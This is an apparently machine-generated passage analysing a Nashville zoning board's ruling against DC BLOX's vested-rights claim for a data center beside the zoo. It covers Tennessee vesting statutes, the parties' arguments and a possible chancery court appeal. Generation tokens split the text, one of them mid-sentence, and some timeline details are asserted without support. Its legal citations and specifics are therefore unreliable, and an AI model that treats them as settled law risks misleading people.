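"You can't change the rules midstream," Hargis told the board, according to The Nashville Focal. He said he loved the new ordinance and looked forward to enforcing it, but felt bound by the law in force when DC BLOX applied.

Hargis was a believable witness because he was arguing for a result he disliked. He was also at odds with much of his own government, since the mayor and council wanted to stop the project. Axios reported in August that Metro officials had signaled they did not consider the property vested.

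State advisers read the 2025 amendment much as Hargis did. O'Hara told Tennessee cities that vested rights for building permits begin at submission. In *Compliance with Public Chapter 1044*, a guide for local governments, McCormick, Torbett and colleagues (2026) write that plans vest when a developer submits them, provided they substantially comply. If the zoo were right that only an issued permit counts, the amendment would have changed very little for building permits, and it's hard to believe the legislature intended that.

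The 2023 act also supports Hargis, perhaps more directly than the vesting statute does. He wrote in his letter that Tennessee law requires the city to review applications under the rules in effect at filing, which is close to the act's wording. If a court enforced that wording as written, DC BLOX might not need a vested right. But the code puts it under the heading "Legislative intent" (Tennessee General Assembly, *Tennessee § 29-43-101*, 2023), and the section contains no procedure or penalty. A court could treat it as a guide to reading other laws instead of a rule that an applicant can enforce.

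Hargis's case was weaker on how he classified the building. The application could comply with the old zoning only if that zoning allowed the building, and he had called the same project an office and then a warehouse. He also wrote that he would have called it a data center if the new rules had been in effect. This doesn't contradict his other labels, since an administrator has to fit a new kind of building into an existing category. But a warehouse doesn't normally need rows of chillers and generators, and Johnston and the zoo disputed the warehouse label too. If neither label fit, DC BLOX could have lost under the old rules as well.

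### The zoo's three arguments

Herbert, who once held Hargis's job as zoning administrator, disagreed with Hargis about the law before the board. The Nashville Focal reported that his main argument was that a right vests only when the city issues a building permit, which DC BLOX did not have.

Before July 2025, this argument would have been almost impossible to rebut for a project without an approved plan, but it is now much more doubtful. Herbert can point to the parts of the statute that still refer to approved or issued permits, but he has to explain why the legislature wrote "submission" into the sentence that creates the right.

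The rejected site plan looks like a stronger argument. Herbert said Metro rejected the plan in June and the rejection stood until the new regulations took effect. If Metro rejected it for a serious defect, the plan did not substantially comply, and DC BLOX gained no right from it, even under the reading that favors developers.

A site plan would have been the company's easier route to a vested right. For a preliminary development plan, the statute clearly locks in the rules in force on the date of submission. A site plan may count as a final plan, which raises the problem with the definition, but the amendment was at least meant to protect a final plan starting on the filing date. The statute's wording is worst for building permit applications, and without a valid site plan, DC BLOX had to rely on its application for one.

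The reason for the rejection is not public, and it could have been anything from a missing signature to a building in the wrong place. A minor error would not rule out substantial compliance under O'Hara's sample definition. DC BLOX could also argue that its July application stood on its own, although Metro might not have been able to approve a building permit while the site plan was unresolved.

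Herbert's third point was that DC BLOX filed its first application before it owned the property and without the owner's required permission. The statute doesn't require an applicant to own the land, because it defines an applicant as "a landowner or developer" responsible for the filing. An application without the owner's permission could still be incomplete if Metro's forms require that permission. MarketStreet had agreed to sell, so its signature should have been easy to get, but that doesn't prove DC BLOX got it.

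In any case, this objection affects only the first application. Before the council's final vote, DC BLOX applied again as the owner.

### A right "vested in a use"

Sloan took a different approach from Hargis. He told the board that DC BLOX was claiming to be "vested in a use", not in a building permit, and that this was enough for the old rules to apply. He called Herbert's argument "legal gymnastics".

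This argument avoided the problem of the missing permit, but it has little clear support in the statute. The law creates rights when a developer submits either of two kinds of development plan or a building permit application, and a zoning administrator's decision about use isn't on that list. Sloan's best support is a catch-all in the definition of a final development plan, which includes "any other land-use approval designation" that a local government uses. Hargis's acceptance of the data center was arguably such a designation.

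The rest of the definition makes that difficult. Unless the local government provides otherwise, a final plan must show the site's boundaries, the location and size of the buildings, and the roads and utilities. The conceptual discussions in March can't have covered all of that. The July floor plans were far more detailed, but a floor plan mainly shows the inside of a building.

It isn't clear why Sloan gave up the argument based on the permit application, since the 2025 amendment seems to give DC BLOX a stronger case there. He may have thought Herbert's point about the missing permit would persuade the board. Or he may have meant only that the company didn't need an issued permit, and press accounts simplified what he said.

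Sloan also told the board that the zoo "does not exist in some pristine, untouched part of town" and pointed to other industrial uses nearby. That argument was relevant to whether the data center would suit the area, but it had little to do with when a right vests.

### The ruling

The board sided with the zoo and found that Hargis had been wrong to decide that DC BLOX had vested rights.

Board chair Ross Pepper described a "statutory conundrum" and called the state law "weirdly written", probably referring to the conflict between submission and approval. Before voting with the zoo, board member Robert Ransom expressed sympathy for DC BLOX, saying, "From a builder-developer standpoint, I see where the applicant is coming from."

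The Nashville Focal's account doesn't explain how Pepper resolved the problem. If the board accepted that only an issued permit counts, its decision rests on a disputed reading of the law. The decision would be easier to defend if the board relied on the rejected site plan or an incomplete application. The board's written order may show which reason it used.

There is also no report that the board decided whether the building was a warehouse. *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback* (Elliott, 2026) describes the appeals as challenges to the finding that the earlier zoning allowed the data center. Once the board ruled that the new rules applied, it had little need to choose a category from the old code, because the new code has one for data centers. The new rules don't allow this data center beside the zoo. The strictest of their distance limits is a half-mile setback for large data centers. The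 old category could matter again if a court overturns the ruling on vested rights.

### The route to chancery court

DC BLOX can appeal to Davidson County Chancery Court. Right after the hearing, a representative said the company had not decided whether to do so, and no decision was public by December 5.

Tennessee law gives a party 60 days to ask a court to review a zoning board's decision, counted from the day the board enters its order. If the board entered the order on the day of the hearing, the deadline is February 1, 2027. A later written order would make the deadline later. A court generally can't hear a petition filed after the deadline.

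The Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Venture Holdings, LLC v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville and Davidson County* (2019) shows how such a case proceeds. Venture wanted to build a waste transfer station on 16 acres of industrial land next to homes and a maker of surgical fabrics. The board heard the case on March 15, 2018, and issued its order five days later. Venture petitioned the chancery court on April 30, lost there in October, and lost again in the Court of Appeals the following April. At a similar pace, DC BLOX would get a first ruling in the summer or fall of 2027 and an appellate ruling in early 2028.

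The company would file for a common law writ of certiorari, an order that brings the board's record before a judge. The judge decides whether the board acted illegally, arbitrarily or fraudulently, or exceeded its authority, and whether any material evidence supports its decision. The judge does not reweigh the evidence, so the decision can stand even if the judge would have voted the other way.

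DC BLOX is in a better position than Venture was. Venture needed a special exception, so the board had to judge how the station would affect its neighbors, and the chancery court gave "great deference" to one of the board's findings on those effects. The main issue for DC BLOX is what a statute means, which is a question of law that courts decide for themselves. A board that misreads a statute has acted illegally, no matter how much evidence it heard.

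The factual questions pose a greater risk to the company because a judge would defer to the board on whether Metro rejected the site plan and whether the July application was complete. DC BLOX could persuade the court that rights vest on submission and still lose because the record contains some evidence that its submission was inadequate. The codes department's statement that the application was complete would help the company, but the court might still uphold the board's decision if any material evidence supported it.

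Sloan's choice of argument could also cause trouble in court. Courts reviewing a board's record are often reluctant to consider a point that nobody raised at the hearing. If he did disclaim reliance on the permit application, Metro's lawyers would probably point that out to the judge. They would be defending the board even though Metro's own zoning administrator was the company's best witness.

DC BLOX has a respectable case on the wording of the 2025 amendment alone, probably a better one than it had in federal court. Its chances depend heavily on why Metro rejected the site plan and what the July application contained.

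Winning in court would not by itself get DC BLOX a building permit. The court might send the case back to the board, which could then have to decide whether the building was ever a warehouse. If DC BLOX prevailed there, Metro would still have to review the company's plans under the old rules.

The statute stops the clock during a moratorium, so the company's three years of protection from July 17, 2026, would run until roughly late November 2029. Metro would still have its power of eminent domain, which a vested right doesn't limit. It could also enforce a newer rule against a vested project if it found in writing that the project seriously threatened public health, safety or welfare and that the developer couldn't fix the problem in a reasonable time. That finding would be difficult to support because there is so little research on how data center noise affects zoo animals.

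If DC BLOX doesn't appeal, it can apply again under the new rules, perhaps with a different layout or a different use for the land. McCormick and colleagues explain that from January 1, 2027, a law will require local officials to comment on a new site plan within 30 business days, or the plan will be automatically approved. Metro would therefore have to meet that deadline for any new Grassmere site plan, even one that plainly broke the distance rules. The law doesn't cover building permits.
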